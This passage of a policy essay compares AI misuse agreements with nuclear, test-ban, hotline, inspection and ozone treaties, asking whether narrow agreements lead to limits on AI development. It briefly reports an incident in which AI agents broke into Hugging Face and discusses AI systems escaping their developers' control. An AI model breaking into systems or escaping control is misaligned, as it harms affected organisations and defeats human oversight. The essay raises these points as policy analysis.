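A committee of all the Security Council's members oversees the resolution, which asked each state to report within six months on the steps it had taken or planned to take. A state could report before passing any new laws, and the committee has no inspectors of its own. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that the resolution did not authorise force and would work only if the committee and supportive governments got states worldwide to carry it out. The council created the committee for two years at most. It extended the mandate by two years in 2006, according to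 Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, and has since extended it to 2032.

The resolution does not change states' rights or obligations regarding their own weapons under existing treaties. It mentions disarmament only in the preamble, which creates no duties. But the duty to account for weapons and guard them has no exception for military stocks, so a nuclear power must protect its warheads from theft. The resolution does not limit how many warheads it may have, and lets it decide what protection is appropriate.

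Pakistan showed how little the resolution demanded. Its ambassador, Munir Akram, voted for it on 28 April 2004. He then said that Pakistan would not accept "any demand for access, much less inspections" of its nuclear facilities, and that it would go on developing its nuclear weapons and missiles (UN Security Council, *4956th meeting*, 2004).

### The argument over leaving out disarmament

Six days before the vote, diplomats from dozens of countries debated the draft in the UN Security Council, and many objected that it left out disarmament. Don MacKay of New Zealand supported the draft but insisted that it was "no substitute" for strong disarmament agreements. He called it a stopgap and hoped it would be a "catalyst to reenergize" other work on disarmament and arms control.

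Other delegates were less hopeful. Peru's ambassador said that since 1965 states had treated non-proliferation and disarmament as two halves of a bargain. South Africa's delegate complained of "only a passing reference to disarmament" and pointed out that the draft did not address proliferation by states. The United Nations' summary of the day's speeches, *Concerns over Draft’s Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent*, reports that Iran's delegate dismissed that reference as cosmetic. Cuba's delegate accused the United States, the draft's main sponsor, of a double standard for producing new nuclear weapons.

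Britain's Adam Thomson, answering for the sponsors, agreed that disarmament mattered but said that adding too many issues would "risk deadlock" and that other forums already existed for it. Spain's ambassador thought more paragraphs on disarmament would dilute the resolution. The objectors won only the reference in the preamble.

Thomson was probably right about deadlock. All five permanent members of the council have nuclear weapons, and each can veto any resolution. Akram, arguing from the other side, agreed that the council could not enforce the obligations of five members that had both the weapons and the veto. A resolution on disarmament was therefore never available, and the realistic alternative to a resolution on terrorists was no resolution, or perhaps a slower treaty on the same subject.

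The debate also shows how fear of further demands can narrow an agreement. Akram had warned that the council might later extend the draft beyond non-state actors. By his account, the sponsors revised it three times. They grouped the binding paragraphs together at Pakistan's request, stated that the resolution would not apply to past events, and made clear that no country would have to join a treaty. China had them delete a reference to interdiction, the practice of stopping suspicious ships and aircraft. These changes helped produce a unanimous vote but made the resolution harder to build on.

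### Two conventions that leave out the military

The United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2005) requires governments to make nuclear terrorism a crime and to prosecute or extradite suspects. These crimes include possessing radioactive material with intent to kill, damaging a nuclear plant to release radiation, and making a credible threat to do so. Governments must also warn each other of planned attacks and name contact points that are always available, although they may withhold information that would endanger their security. The convention took effect in July 2007 and had 120 parties by July 2025, according to United Nations treaty records.

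Article 4 exempts armed forces from the convention when they are at war, and when they carry out official duties that other international law governs. The convention therefore makes it an offence for a private individual to build a nuclear device in order to kill people, but not for a soldier to load a warhead onto a missile under orders. The same article states that the convention does not address "in any way" whether states may lawfully use or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

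The military exclusion was already in an earlier United Nations draft, from the General Assembly session that opened in 1998. Some governments resisted it for years because they feared it would imply that states could lawfully use nuclear weapons. The dispute, which the sentence on legality helped to settle, delayed the rules on terrorism and produced no rules on state arsenals.

The older Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in 1980 and took effect in 1987, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM)*. Its protection rules originally covered only civilian material in transit between countries. For their own military material, governments gave each other only an understanding in the convention's preamble that it "is and will continue to be accorded stringent physical protection".

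In 1999 several members of this convention asked for broader rules, and in 2005 governments adopted an amendment by consensus (Mondaq, *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*). The amendment extends protection to civilian nuclear material that a country uses or stores at home, and to civilian nuclear plants (UK Government, *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, 2009). It also covers sabotage and sets out twelve principles, from licensing and inspection by national authorities to emergency plans.

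But the amendment states in a separate paragraph that the convention "shall not apply to nuclear material used or retained for military purposes". The amendment took effect in 2016, 36 years after the original convention opened for signature. By then the rules had expanded from shipments by lorry and sea to whole power stations, while the exclusion of military stocks had become more explicit.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

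Barack Obama brought heads of government into this work. In a speech in Prague in April 2009, he committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons and proposed a summit on securing nuclear material. Representatives of 47 countries attended it in Washington in April 2010. More than 50 countries took part in each of the later summits, in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

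The summits relied mainly on voluntary promises. A country might offer to give up its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in research reactors but also in bombs, or to join one of the conventions. At the last summit, Obama said that governments had made about 260 such commitments and fulfilled three-quarters of them. He also said that they had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, enough for more than 150 nuclear weapons.

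Most of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material was outside this effort. Estimates from the summit years put about 83% of it in military and other non-civilian stocks. At the first summit, leaders affirmed that each state was responsible for securing all its nuclear material, including the material in its weapons, but they set up no way to check. The United States went a little further in 2016, when it published a new total for its highly enriched uranium, including military stocks. This disclosure was useful, but it didn't commit any state to reducing its arsenal.

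Russia stayed away from the 2016 summit, and leaders have not held another. They passed the remaining work to the United Nations, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Interpol and two international partnerships, while officials from interested countries formed a contact group to follow up on the summit promises. On the stepping-stone view, standing offices should survive quarrels between governments. The committee and the conventions did survive, but the summits ended, and only the leaders who met there could have agreed to cut arsenals.

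| Rules | Main duty | Treatment of states' own weapons | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | Outlaw help for non-state actors and guard dangerous materials | States must guard them, with no limit on numbers and no inspections | Committee's mandate grew from two years to 28 |
| Nuclear terrorism convention | Prosecute or extradite offenders | Leaves out official military activity and takes no position on legality | More parties, same scope |
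| Physical protection convention | Protect civilian material | Excludes military material | From international transport to domestic storage and nuclear plants |
| Nuclear Security Summits | Keep voluntary promises | Each state remains responsible for its own material | Ended in 2016, with other bodies continuing the work |

### The promise of disarmament in Article VI

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five members as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article VI commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Members without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five hold them to their promise but have not kept their own commitment under Article VI.

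Resolution 1540 strengthened the complaint because it gave every state new duties while adding none on disarmament for the five nuclear-weapon states. During the 2004 debate, Algeria's ambassador recalled that the five had committed themselves only four years earlier to eliminating their stockpiles. Indonesia's delegate called the draft one-sided and said that non-proliferation could not advance without matching progress on disarmament. India, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty, also objected to an "exclusive focus on non-proliferation". It did so even though it benefited from the imbalance and had itself proposed General Assembly resolutions on keeping such weapons from terrorists.

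The nuclear powers deny that they have abandoned the promise. They can point out that Article VI sets no deadline and that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Critics answer that the remaining weapons are being replaced with newer ones and that a duty without a deadline is easy to postpone. Both sides have a case, but the fall in warheads is weak evidence of the terrorism rules' effect. Most of it came before 2004, as the Cold War ended and the United States and Russia no longer wanted so many weapons.

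In 2004 the nuclear powers did not present the terrorism rules as progress on disarmament under Article VI, as they probably would have if they had been using the rules to excuse inaction. After the vote, the American ambassador, James Cunningham, said that the steps in the resolution did "not take the place of" commitments under the non-proliferation treaties. Russia's ambassador said that the sponsors had not meant to replace any disarmament treaty. When members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on an action plan in 2010, they listed the protection of nuclear material under non-proliferation and kept disarmament in a separate chapter.

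These statements were partly tactical, because the sponsors needed votes from countries that cared about disarmament. A government can also benefit from a distraction without mentioning it, and Akram warned that attention to terrorists should not "deflect attention" from existing arsenals. Still, nobody in the 2004 debate defended the resolution as a form of disarmament, so the case is a poor match for the substitution argument, in which leaders present a misuse agreement as a solution to everything.

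### Why disarmament talks failed

The rules against nuclear terrorism did not expand into limits on the size of state arsenals, but they could have blocked disarmament only by slowing talks that were making progress. The speeches of 2004 suggest that the talks had already stalled. Akram described the Conference on Disarmament, the main UN body for negotiating disarmament treaties, as already paralysed, and blamed one or two major states for refusing to negotiate on nuclear disarmament and on weapons in space. Chile's ambassador complained that some governments had abused the consensus rule to block a treaty against producing material for nuclear weapons and a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. MacKay thought the council had to act because governments had lacked the will to strengthen the older agreements, so on his account the failure of the harder talks led to the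 easier agreement.

Later failures also had causes unrelated to Resolution 1540. From 2009 Pakistan blocked talks on the production treaty because it feared that a ban would lock in India's larger stock of fissile material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference failed in 2015 over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and again in 2022 because Russia objected to passages about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

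Countries that wanted disarmament also kept pressing for it. In 2017, a year after the last summit, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether. This suggests that the terrorism rules had not made campaigners complacent. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, and the continued pressure did not change those states' policies.

The disarmament that did happen was not a result of the terrorism rules either. The United States and Russia signed New START, which capped their long-range nuclear weapons, a few days before the first summit in April 2010. Both came from the agenda Obama had set out in Prague, which explains why they came so close together. The treaty expired in February 2026, even though the 1540 committee and the conventions were still in place.

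The rules could still have had a small effect on disarmament. After the attacks of September 2001, officials who might have worked on arsenals may have moved to counterterrorism, and no vote or speech would show what they would otherwise have achieved. But they would most likely have moved even without Resolution 1540, because the attacks had changed their governments' priorities. Disarmament was also already unlikely, so the rules could not have made it much less likely. Nuclear history gives good reason to doubt that an AI misuse agreement will by itself lead states to accept limits on themselves, and much less reason to fear that it will prevent them from doing so.

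### Two differences between nuclear material and AI

Diplomats could exclude military nuclear material because they could tell it apart from civilian material. Warheads and civilian reactors are usually kept in different places and run by different organisations, and the same uranium cannot be in both at once. AI cannot be divided as cleanly, because a company can train a model in one data centre and sell it to both hospitals and armed forces. Zheng Lefeng, who cites the nuclear precedent in the Brookings essays, warns that it cannot be applied directly to AI, since models and computing power are spread across civilian businesses, often beyond effective state oversight.

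This could make AI misuse rules more likely than nuclear terrorism rules to lead to broader limits. A rule requiring developers to test whether their models could help someone misuse pathogens would cover many of the models that a development limit would restrict, unless governments exempted them. But negotiators who wanted to protect their own programmes might seek a broad exemption for national security. Because one model can have both civilian and military uses, that exemption could also remove much of the agreement's value against terrorists.

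The other difference is that security against theft would not prevent loss of control, because the danger can begin inside the developer's own systems, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A well-guarded warhead stays in its bunker, and keeping terrorists away from it removes one danger without weakening the protection that the nuclear powers believe their arsenals give them against each other. A government that came to believe its own AI programme could escape its control would have a reason to accept limits on it, and the nuclear powers never had a comparable reason to give up their bombs. It would also be deciding whether to build something new, while the nuclear powers in 2004 were being asked to give up weapons they had relied on for decades.

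## Narrow treaties and whether they were later extended

The rules against nuclear terrorism were never extended to limit states, but a few other modest agreements did lead to stricter ones. The treaties that protect the ozone layer are the best-known success, while nuclear test bans, crisis hotlines and nuclear inspections have more mixed records. All of these are closer than the terrorism rules to the harder AI problem of limiting loss of control, because they dealt with what governments and their own industries did.

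### The partial test ban of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's borders. The three governments had spent eight years trying to ban all tests. In the preamble, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, they said they were "determined to continue negotiations to this end", but set no date.

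The treaty moved nuclear testing underground without slowing it. The yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* add up to 600 tests by the end of 1963 and 1,456 since then. Countries averaged about 46 tests a year from 1951 to 1963 and about 44 a year from 1964 to 1996. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that the United States tested more in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. But the three powers had suspended testing from late 1958 until September 1961, so the earlier five years are an unusually low baseline.

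Continued testing was part of the price of ratification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed forces, feared that the treaty would make the country drop its guard. According to Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, they demanded four safeguards in return for their support:

- "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests to improve American weapons
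- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better ways to detect foreign tests and follow foreign nuclear programmes.

President John F. Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders written assurances on these points, and two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. His assurances committed the United States to vigorous underground testing, the only kind that remained legal. By 1971 a defence official was crediting underground tests with making two new missile systems far more effective, which gave the armed forces another reason to oppose a complete ban. A president who needed the Senate's consent to an AI misuse treaty might face a similar demand, such as a promise to train more capable models faster.

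### What happened to public pressure

Much of the opposition to nuclear testing came from concern about fallout. Radioactive strontium had turned up in wheat and milk. In late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the testing moratorium then in force. After the treaty, the campaign shrank quickly. Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention in spring 1964, and the organisation disbanded. Boyer reports that the share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965.

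Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, conclude that the treaty's success unexpectedly reduced public pressure for a comprehensive ban and government action on one, because it removed the most visible part of the arms race. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* also links the decline in pressure to the end of public worry about fallout.

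Boyer gives several other causes. The Cuban missile crisis had passed and relations with Moscow were improving, so people had some reason to be less afraid of war. Nuclear power gave the atom a friendlier image, and nuclear strategy became too technical for most people to follow. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some campaigners were exhausted. Many others soon turned their attention to the Vietnam War. The polls can't separate these causes because they were taken six years apart, and the missile crisis, the treaty and the thaw all came in between.

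Still, the test ban is probably the best historical evidence for the substitution view. A partial agreement removed the harm people could see, and the dangerous activity continued out of sight. AI could follow the same pattern. Fraud and cyberattacks have victims who complain, but the public sees little of an unreleased model inside a company, just as it saw little of underground nuclear tests in Nevada.

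### Whether a complete ban was available

In 1963 a complete ban on nuclear tests was probably out of reach. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace the failure to a dispute over inspections, which the United States wanted in order to tell underground tests from earthquakes. The Soviet Union would accept two or three a year, while Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Premier Nikita Khrushchev hated the idea of foreign inspectors and withdrew even that offer before the final talks. The Joint Chiefs could also have blocked a complete ban in the Senate.

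It is harder to say whether public pressure over fallout would have produced a complete ban a few years later if atmospheric tests had continued. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, public opinion alone would probably not have secured even the limited treaty. The essay attributes the treaty to the shock of the Cuban crisis and Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race. If that is right, the loss of public pressure hurt the chances of a complete ban less than it seems.

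The partial ban also had a large benefit of its own. Burr and Montford cite a tentative government study finding that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Only France and China tested in the atmosphere after 1963, and both had stopped by 1980. The treaty may have delayed a complete ban somewhat, but it was very likely still worth signing.

### From the partial ban to the comprehensive one

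The next steps were small. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate did not consent to the treaty until 1990, after the two governments had renegotiated its verification rules.

In 1988 six countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, tried to turn the partial ban into a complete one by amending it. A third of the treaty's parties could demand a conference to consider an amendment, and one met in January 1991. But any amendment needed the votes of all three original parties, and the United States announced that it would block this one.

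The Cold War was ending by then, and this had more effect than the amendment. Moscow stopped testing in 1991. Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, and in 1993 it set up a programme to maintain American weapons expertise without tests. Negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994 but ended without consensus in the Conference on Disarmament. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026), 33 years after the partial ban.

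The comprehensive test ban treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States and China among the nine, along with Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Countries have nonetheless carried out fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades. This restraint is fragile, since the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to start testing again.

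### The hotline and the arms limits of 1972

The United States proposed a direct line between Washington and Moscow in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. The two governments signed the agreement in June 1963. It required each to maintain its end of the link and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines* describes the agreement as the first break in a stalemate over arms control.

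More demanding agreements followed. In September 1971 the two countries signed the accident-measures agreement, promising to guard their weapons against accidental or unauthorised use and to tell each other at once about any such incident that risked a nuclear explosion. In May 1972 they limited themselves to two anti-missile sites each and froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years.

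That order makes the hotline look like a step toward arms limits, but the 1971 agreement to improve it came out of arms limitation talks that had begun in 1969. FAS's *Hotline* explains that the delegations to those talks set up one working group on accidents and another on improving the hotline. The staff of the original hotline had not brought about the talks.

The 1972 limits also have a good explanation that doesn't involve the hotline. The Soviet Union had nearly caught up in missiles, so neither side would have to accept permanent inferiority. Satellites could count launch sites without inspectors, which removed the problem that had prevented a complete test ban. Both governments also wanted to avoid an expensive race to build missile defences.

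Events in 1984 give another reason to doubt the connection between the hotline and arms limits. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement … To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* records that the two governments agreed that July to expand the hotline again. Arms talks were suspended then because the Soviet Union had walked out the previous year. Rivals can evidently improve a crisis line while making no progress on limits. The hotline may have helped less directly, by making it easier to get through the 1967 Middle East war without a clash that would have ruined later talks, but nobody can show how likely such a clash was.

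### Nuclear inspections before and after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspection rules, called safeguards, began with small reactors in 1961. By 1968 they also covered large reactors and the plants that process fuel, but only where a country or its supplier had put the facility under inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its civilian nuclear material, and in 1971 the agency's board approved a model agreement for these broader safeguards.

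Inspectors still concentrated on what governments declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections while it ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the inspectors regularly visited. They learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much wider access.

The agency's board reacted within a year, confirming in 1992 that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites under existing agreements. When they tried this in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. In 1997 the board approved the model Additional Protocol, under which governments report on much more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of centrifuges. It also lets inspectors visit at short notice and take environmental samples. More than 140 countries now have such a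 protocol in force, though each had to agree separately.

Powerful states wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and they might have created strict inspections even without an existing inspectorate. But the case of biological weapons shows that this motive may not be enough. In 1992 Russia admitted to the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, a shock comparable to Iraq's, yet negotiations over inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectorate for governments to build on. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because biology is also harder to inspect and drug companies worried about their trade secrets, but it does suggest that a standing body helps governments respond to a shock.

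This is the most encouraging case for people who expect institutions to take on harder work, but the added duties fell mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers decide which of their own civilian sites to offer for inspection, and their weapons programmes remain outside the system. In a misuse agreement led by the United States and China, those two would be in the position of the nuclear powers.

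### The ozone treaties

Members of the Vienna Convention of March 1985 promised only to cooperate on research, monitor the ozone layer, exchange information and take "appropriate measures" against harmful activities. The convention set no limit on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy ozone. Governments had tried to agree on controls but failed, because the United States and its allies wanted to ban most uses in spray cans while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity.

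The conference postponed the dispute but also passed a resolution asking the United Nations Environment Programme to continue talks on CFCs and aim for a protocol in 1987. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September of that year. It required them to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

They then tightened it repeatedly. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. Later amendments added other chemicals, most recently in 2016. Production and use of the controlled ozone-destroying substances have fallen by about 98% since 1990.

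Events outside the treaties also helped. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Scientists had not yet established its cause when the 1987 deal was negotiated, and negotiators largely set it aside, so it influenced the deal less directly than people often assume. By 1988 the evidence against CFCs was strong, and that probably did more to speed up the cuts of the 1990s. DuPont, the largest producer, had also come out in favour of international limits in 1986, and substitutes were within reach.

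Without the Vienna Convention, the countries that wanted controls would probably have kept pressing for them, and the ozone hole would still have alarmed people. The convention probably sped up agreement on controls by giving negotiators a forum, a research programme and a date. Dimitrov points out that only a few industries caused the damage, which also helped because governments could bargain with a handful of companies.

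### Conditions that helped agreements grow

The table compares the four sequences on five conditions that might explain why some grew and others stalled.

| Condition | Partial test ban | Hotline | Nuclear inspections | Ozone treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific or technical body | None under the treaty | None | Permanent inspectorate | Expert panels |
| Scheduled review | None | None | Regular board meetings | At least every four years |
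| Tightening without a new treaty | No, and three countries could each veto amendments | No | Partly, by board decision | Yes, for chemicals already covered |
| Cheap alternative to the restricted activity | Underground tests, but none to testing itself until the 1990s | Not applicable | Civilian nuclear power | Substitute chemicals |
| Later shock | End of the Cold War | None that led to limits | Iraq's secret programme | Ozone hole |

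Four cases can't show which condition mattered most, particularly since the ozone treaties had all five. But they do show that some conditions are not sufficient alone. The biological weapons scandal was a shock that produced no inspections. Experts were not enough for the test ban either. In 1958 scientists from both blocs agreed in less than two months on a network of about 170 monitoring posts, and their governments then argued about inspections for five years.

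Practical alternatives seem more important than their place in such lists suggests. The nuclear powers could accept the partial test ban because they could replace atmospheric tests with underground ones. They had no replacement for testing altogether, and the United States did not sign a complete ban until it had a programme for maintaining its weapons without tests. Companies could give up CFCs and still sell refrigerators. A government asked to stop training more capable AI has no comparable substitute today. It could get more from existing models, but it would still fear that a rival was building better ones.

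Who bears the burden also matters, and may underlie several of the other differences. The United States blocked the test-ban amendment in 1991 because it would have restricted the US weapons programme, but championed stricter nuclear inspections that would mostly take place in other countries. A government is more likely to accept a procedure for tightening an agreement if it expects others to do most of the extra work. Good procedures may therefore partly reflect the parties' existing desire for strict rules.

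### Clauses with some evidence behind them

Drafters of an AI misuse agreement can write procedures into the text, but they can't arrange a shock or invent a cheap alternative to frontier training. The following sample clauses assume that the United States and China sign first and other countries join later.

> *Adjustments.* The parties may tighten the tests and thresholds in the annex by joint decision. A change takes effect after six months and needs no new ratification.

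A clause that lets the parties tighten existing limits without new ratification has the strongest precedent. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can speed up cuts in chemicals the protocol already covers, and the decision binds all parties. In an AI agreement with only two leading parties, a majority vote would mean little, so each would keep a veto. The clause would still spare an American president from having to find 67 Senate votes for every change. It would not let the parties add a development limit, just as the Montreal Protocol's parties could not cover new chemicals without amendments that governments ratified.

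> *Review of loss of control.* Within 24 months of signature, the parties shall open talks on the risk of losing control of AI systems. Within 36 months they shall decide whether to negotiate limits on development, and they shall publish their reasons.

The Vienna conference set a target date that negotiators met, while the partial test ban promised further talks without a date, and a comprehensive ban took another 33 years. This suggests that setting a date helps, though the ozone negotiators also had an easier problem. Regular reviews can't make states willing to extend a treaty, as the failed conferences on nuclear disarmament show. The duty to publish reasons is less supported by evidence, but it would make a refusal easier to notice and provide the records needed to judge whether the misuse agreement was replacing loss-of-control limits.

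> A panel of independent scientists shall report every two years on both misuse and loss of control. Governments may comment on its findings but may not change them.

The ozone panels are evidence for this clause because governments used the panels' assessments each time they required deeper cuts. The experience of the 1958 experts is a warning that scientific agreement carries less weight when acting on it would expose military secrets. An AI panel would probably be most useful for settling, before a crisis, what counts as a dangerous result.

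> *Incident reports.* Each party shall notify the other within 72 hours of any serious incident in which an AI system acts outside its authorised limits. This applies to unreleased systems and to incidents that no outsider caused.

In the accident-measures agreement of 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about dangerous accidents with their own nuclear weapons. The agreement is a close precedent for a duty to report AI incidents. It shows that rival governments will accept such a duty, but not that the duty leads to limits, because arms talks were already under way. An AI version would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It would depend on domestic reporting laws, because companies might hide embarrassing incidents from their own governments.

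### Clauses that are plausible only

> *Scope.* This agreement concerns the misuse of AI by non-state actors. It does not settle the risk of losing control of AI systems or prejudice any later agreement on that risk.

The partial test ban contained almost the same clause. It was "without prejudice" to a treaty banning all tests, but the public still lost interest. The countries that proposed the 1988 amendment could cite the wording as a promise, so such a clause may be useful to diplomats. It is easy to include, but it can't be relied on to keep voters or legislators worried about loss of control.

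> If an AI system causes serious harm that nobody intended, the parties shall meet in emergency session within 30 days to consider further measures, including limits on development.

The response to Iraq suggests that an existing body can act quickly after a shock. But that body had inspectors, lawyers and decades of experience, which a duty to meet would not provide. A meeting held so soon might also happen before investigators knew what had gone wrong.

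> *Alternatives.* The parties shall fund joint research into AI systems that provide economic and scientific benefits without the abilities most likely to lead to loss of control.

In 1990 governments created a fund that helped developing countries replace ozone-destroying chemicals, which made the stricter cuts easier for them to accept. But the fund paid for substitutes that industry could already make or was close to making. The AI clause would fund research into a substitute that may not exist, and that research could also help either country build more capable systems.

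## Studies of whether a first agreement helps or hinders the next

To estimate how an earlier agreement affects a later one, social scientists have compared many treaties, modelled how governments bargain, measured tariffs product by product and run experiments on public support. Most of this work concerns arms control, trade and climate policy, so its results apply to AI only where the incentives are similar.

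### Compliance and depth

By the early 1990s a group of legal scholars and political scientists had noticed that states keep most of their treaties, usually without any threat of punishment. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two of its leading members, blamed most breaches on unclear wording, governments' limited capacity, and social or economic changes outside their control. They thought consultation, technical help and openness would solve these problems better than sanctions. If they were right, governments could write more ambitious treaties and expect states to keep those too.

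Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that high compliance with existing treaties doesn't show that states would keep more demanding ones. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether fewer rehearsals make school orchestras worse. She goes to 15 concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and 15 in a district that has made no cuts, and hears about equally few mistakes in both. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. Governments also tend to choose treaties they can keep, since they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break. High compliance may therefore mean only that states promised what was easy.

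To tell which, an observer has to know an agreement's depth. Downs and colleagues suggest roughly estimating what states would have done without a treaty from either what they were doing when they signed it or the trend over the preceding years. Suppose nine out of ten AI companies already block requests for help with pathogens, and a misuse agreement requires all ten to do so. If all ten obey, compliance is 100%, but the agreement has changed only one company's behaviour.

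Downs and colleagues found that few of the arms agreements the United States had made since 1945 had much depth. The 1972 freeze on land-based missile launchers came when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those already under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have allowed 40% more land-based missiles with multiple warheads and 50–70% more nuclear weapons in total.

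Later agreements were deeper. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of weapons, and the 1991 START treaty cut the long-range warheads it covered by about 40%. Downs and colleagues accept that deep agreements exist, but they discount these two because the Soviet political system was collapsing. That is reasonable for START, which was signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but less convincing for the 1987 treaty. Setting aside the deepest agreements also makes the shallow ones look more typical than they were.

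They raise the same doubt about the Montreal Protocol, citing James Murdoch and Todd Sandler's conclusion that it formalized cuts polluters were already prepared to make. They add that most of the cuts came before ratification. On this account, the first controls on ozone-destroying chemicals required less change than their results suggest. The criticism applies less clearly to the complete phase-outs that governments agreed in the 1990s, but it is still a reason not to credit the ozone treaties with the whole fall in production.

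### Enforcement of deeper agreements

Downs and colleagues argue that enforcement matters more as agreements become deeper, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their model, states punish cheating by suspending cooperation for some number of periods. Let G be what a state gains by cheating once, C what it loses in each period of suspended cooperation, and δ the value it puts on the next period compared with the present one. Suspension for T periods deters cheating if

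G ≤ C × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T)

With δ at 0.95, the value they use, a two-period suspension deters cheating only if the gain is at most about 1.85 times C. Permanent suspension raises the limit to 19 times C. In their example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. A two-period suspension is enough to uphold a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, while permanent suspension can sustain a cut of up to about 37%.

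The history of world trade rules fits this pattern. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in 1947 with 23 members and weak enforcement, since a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Members had imposed authorised sanctions only once before the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. Under the WTO's rules, a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. Members also made deeper commitments at the same time, which Downs and colleagues doubt they would have done without the stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues see the same pattern in European integration, where governments gave the European Court of Justice more power to punish breaches as they agreed to cooperate more closely.

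The GATT also gives some support to the stepping-stone view, because a loosely enforced agreement developed into a stricter one. But that took almost half a century, and all the members wanted better access to each other's markets. A misuse agreement would not start with a similar shared interest in limiting AI development.

Downs and colleagues also describe a first agreement that failed before a different kind of rule succeeded. In 1954 governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges remained at least three times the legal limit and sometimes far more. In 1978 governments instead required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and almost every owner complied. The first agreement gave governments a forum and two decades of experience, but the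 second worked because it regulated equipment and had costly penalties. Misuse rules, like the discharge limits, would mostly cover what people do with AI, while the most promising checks on development limits involve chips and data centres.

Stronger penalties might also have helped the Washington Naval Treaty, which R Street Institute cites as a warning against limits. Downs and colleagues report that several parties exceeded the treaty's limits, Japan most systematically. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each displaced nearly 36,000 tons, though the treaty allowed 33,000. Governments did little about their rivals' violations because they did not want to retaliate. A misuse agreement without penalties would give the United States and China no practice in responding to such violations.

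Downs and colleagues chose several of their cases as counterexamples to the claim that enforcement hardly matters, so the cases aren't a random sample. They also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Governments could therefore accept a deep AI limit with weak penalties if they came to see uncontrolled development as a danger to themselves, whether or not they had signed a misuse agreement first.

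### Starting with the most willing states

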